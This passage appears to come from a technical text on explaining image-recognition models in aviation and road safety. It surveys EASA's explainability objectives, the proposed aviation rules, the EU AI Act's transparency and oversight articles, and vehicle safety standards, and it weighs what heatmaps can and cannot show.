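In a road accident, the cause may lie outside the recogniser. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the failure from the car's logs. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Heatmaps might have helped to explain why the labels kept changing, but no heatmap of a single image could have shown that the software was discarding her earlier positions.

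To compute attributions after an accident, investigators need the original sensor data and the exact version of the model that was running. They also need the settings of any later steps, such as thresholds and tracking. With these, they can replay the event, change one thing at a time and see whether the failure still occurs.

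## What do safety rules ask of an explanation?

Investigators can replay a failure only if the system kept the necessary data, and safety rules can make keeping it a condition of entering service. They can also require explanations for the people who build, approve and use the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out such requirements in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper, which is guidance rather than law, lists objectives that a company seeking approval should expect to meet, including EXP-01 to EXP-19 on explainability. Valentin and colleagues designed the runway monitor described earlier with this guidance in mind.

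### Explanations for two audiences

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people information on how an AI application produces its results. The information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with appropriate detail and timing. These requirements depend on who receives the explanation, so EASA distinguishes two kinds.

Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. They need a detailed view of the model to link its outputs to its inputs, find bias that remains after training and check for unintended behaviour. Operational explainability is for the people who work with the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. For example, a list of the filters that helped to locate a runway corner may help an engineer find a fault, but a pilot could not use it while landing.

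How much the operator needs to know also depends on how much authority the system has:

| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Adds to what people perceive, for example by marking other aircraft on a display | Nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design |
| 1B | Helps people choose, for example between diversion routes | Needed to support the decision |
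| 2A and 2B | Acts by itself under full human oversight | Needed to work with the system |
| 3A | Acts by itself while a person monitors remotely | Needed to decide when to override it |
| 3B | Acts without anyone involved | None, because there is no operator |

EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every level. But a recogniser that only marks other aircraft for the pilot is at level 1A, so the guidance calls for no special explanation in the cockpit.

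### Five attributes of a useful explanation

From level 1B upwards, EASA proposes five attributes by which to assess an operational explanation:

- **Understandability.** The explanation is clear and unambiguous, and the user can make sense of it in the context of the task.
- **Relevance.** The user can judge from it whether the system's decision or action is appropriate.
- **Level of abstraction.** The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system.
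- **Timeliness.** The explanation comes when the user needs it, and more detail is available on request.
- **Validity.** The applicant ensures that the explanation is valid.

Relevance is a hard standard for a heatmap to meet, because judging whether an output is appropriate requires people to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and in several of the user studies heatmaps hardly helped them do so. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the elements of the situation that the system took into account and the weight of each, which is close to an attribution. It also suggests including the system's goal, training conditions and data source, none of which a heatmap shows.

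The guidance on timing gives little reason to show a heatmap in an emergency. EASA expects users to need concise explanations when time is short. In some time-critical situations it sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so the explanation can come afterwards. But some information has to come before the system acts. For example, if the system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies.

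EASA also counts what users learn in training as a form of explainability, which it calls "latent explainability". Attributions may be more useful in this training than on a cockpit display. If engineers have confirmed that a runway recogniser relies on the threshold markings, instructors can teach pilots to expect trouble when snow covers the markings. The pilots then don't have to interpret a heatmap during the approach.

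Validity is the closest of the five attributes to faithfulness, but it is the only one for which EASA suggests no way to meet the objectives. An applicant who chose heatmaps would have to show that they are valid using tests such as deletion curves or planted shortcuts, even though these tests often give conflicting results.

### Monitoring, warnings and trust

Several objectives concern the system's operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its developers designed it. For a runway recogniser, these might include distances of up to 5 kilometres and sun angles from 0 to 90 degrees. The system should be able to monitor:

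- whether its inputs stay within this domain, in both their range and their distribution (EXP-05),
- whether its outputs stay within the expected performance limits (EXP-06), and
- whether its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07).

Range and distribution are separate checks. A single approach towards a low sun may be within the permitted range, but if most approaches at a new airport face a low sun, the distribution no longer matches the one the developers assumed.

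The confidence estimate has to come from measurements or a quantified uncertainty (EXP-04). An ensemble can supply such an estimate, although someone still has to check that high confidence goes with small errors. A heatmap doesn't, because it divides up a score without showing how likely the output is to be right. EXP-06 is difficult for any monitor to meet, since nobody knows the correct output during a flight. Software can check whether four runway corners form a plausible shape, but the small errors that matter in a landing may pass.

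If operating conditions become unsafe, users should receive a warning in time to take corrective action (EXP-19), and their training should include procedures for responding to such warnings (EXP-18).

EASA notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust. Trust should fall when the system is failing. But EASA also lists building trust among the purposes of operational explanations, and it allows for explanations given after a decision to reinforce trust. When the decision was wrong, building trust conflicts with warning the user. A user study that supports an application for approval should therefore include wrong outputs and measure whether people trust them less.

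### What the system has to record

EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after the event. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates.

EASA distinguishes three uses for the data. In the first, the organisation that operates the system monitors its safety from day to day. In the second, the applicant looks for departures from expected behaviour, such as a gradual drift of the inputs away from the conditions assumed in development. For both uses, the record should show what each deviation was, when it happened and, where applicable, how severe it was. It should also contain the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

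The third use is accident investigation. The record should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, see when communication between the system and its user failed, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. On an aircraft, this requires a memory unit that survives a crash and keeps its data for a long time without power.

The record doesn't have to contain heatmaps, because investigators can compute them later. But camera images take up a lot of space. An uncompressed colour video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames per second produces

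1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 187 million bytes per second

or about 670 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this greatly but also changes the pixels, so investigators would need to check that the replayed model gives the recorded outputs before they trust a heatmap of the replay.

### From guidance to proposed aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn general guidance into detailed specifications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability, human oversight and safety risk mitigation among its main elements. The proposal also keeps the idea of grading systems by both their authority and their effect on safety. EASA told Halldale that the most significant change was a common framework for trustworthy AI in all areas of aviation.

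A second proposal is meant to connect this framework to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other areas. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It had apparently not appeared by 10 September, when Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, still described it as a future step. By then, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal. The second proposal is also missing from a list of the agency's recent AI publications in a paper that EASA (2026) presented at a conference that month.

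The list does include a draft third issue of the concept paper, from 3 June 2026. According to EASA, it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems. A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft keeps the split between operational and development explainability. It also describes a new idea, in which an independent technical system oversees systems that nobody watches. The overseeing system would need signals that software can check, so a picture made for people would be of little use to it.

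### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in many sectors. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe any ability it has to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its abilities and limits, detect and deal with anomalies, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

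A heatmap could be one of these interpretation tools, but neither article requires one. A clear list of known weaknesses, a reliable alarm and a stop button may improve oversight more. The user studies are also directly relevant to Article 14, because a heatmap that leads people to accept wrong outputs undermines the aim of limiting over-reliance.

The EU has postponed both articles. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The date now depends on the type of system, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains:

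| Type of system | Example | Articles 13 and 14 apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | Remote identification of people by their faces | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | Many medical devices that read X-rays | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B | Aircraft and cars | Not directly |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The amendment may reduce the requirements that apply to medical devices. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a mechanism that can limit the Act where a sector's law already has similar AI requirements.

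For aircraft and cars, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors. In aviation this happens through Article 108, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. The aviation rules, not the dates in the table, therefore determine when the maker of a landing system will have to provide explanations.

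### Road vehicles and general standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when no part has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles and calls for a safety argument backed by evidence.

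Attributions can help with the search for triggering conditions. If heatmaps suggest that a detector recognises pedestrians mainly by their legs, engineers should test it on pedestrians behind parked cars. But a heatmap can't show how often the detector fails. If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability of n independent tests without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 independent tests without a miss. Engineers therefore need around 30,000 independent tests without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians under the tested conditions. Successive frames of the same pedestrian don't count as independent tests, and heatmaps can't replace these tests, however many look convincing.

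ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, covers AI explanations in general. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. In the specification's terms, a heatmap is usually "local", because it covers a single output, and "post hoc", because the analysis happens after training. The specification also covers numerical, written and example-based explanations, and ways to evaluate them. It describes its list of approaches as non-exhaustive, so it gives developers a vocabulary and a set of options without requiring a particular technique.

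### Which requirements could a heatmap meet?

EASA lists heatmaps, which it calls "saliency maps", in EXP-03 among possible methods for explaining single outputs, along with local approximations such as LIME and pictures of a network's activations. It calls these examples illustrative and expects them to change as research advances. The applicant has to choose the methods, document them and match them to the stated needs. Articles 13 and 14 don't prescribe a method either.

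| Requirement | What a heatmap can contribute | Other evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link outputs to inputs (EXP-02) | Regions that may matter | Changes to those regions, with the effect on the output |
| Find remaining bias (EXP-02) | Visible shortcuts in a definite place | Images that separate the cue from the object, and tests for cues such as compression |
| Rule out unintended behaviour (EXP-02) | Single examples of it | Tests across the whole operational design domain |
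| Let users judge an output (EXP-12) | Possibly a place to look | A study with real users that includes wrong outputs |
| Ensure validity (EXP-17) | Nothing by itself | Faithfulness tests on the model in question |
| Monitor inputs and confidence (EXP-04 to EXP-07) | At most an extra signal | Input checks and tested uncertainty estimates |
| Reconstruct an accident (EXP-09) | A later analysis of the recorded images | Inputs, outputs, the user's actions and the exact model |

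Heatmaps are most useful in the first two rows, where engineers have time to test what a map suggests.

Even a valid explanation wouldn't be enough to get a neural network approved for the most critical functions. Aviation components are graded by how serious their failure would be, with A as the most demanding level. For networks that learn from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications below level B. For models that learn without labels, the most demanding level allowed is D. This stricter limit might also apply to a monitor built on a sparse autoencoder, since autoencoders learn without labels.

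EASA also accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box" enough to meet every objective. They may then have to reduce the remaining risk in another way. For a landing system, this could mean comparing the camera-based runway position with one from an independent navigation system and abandoning the approach when the two disagree.
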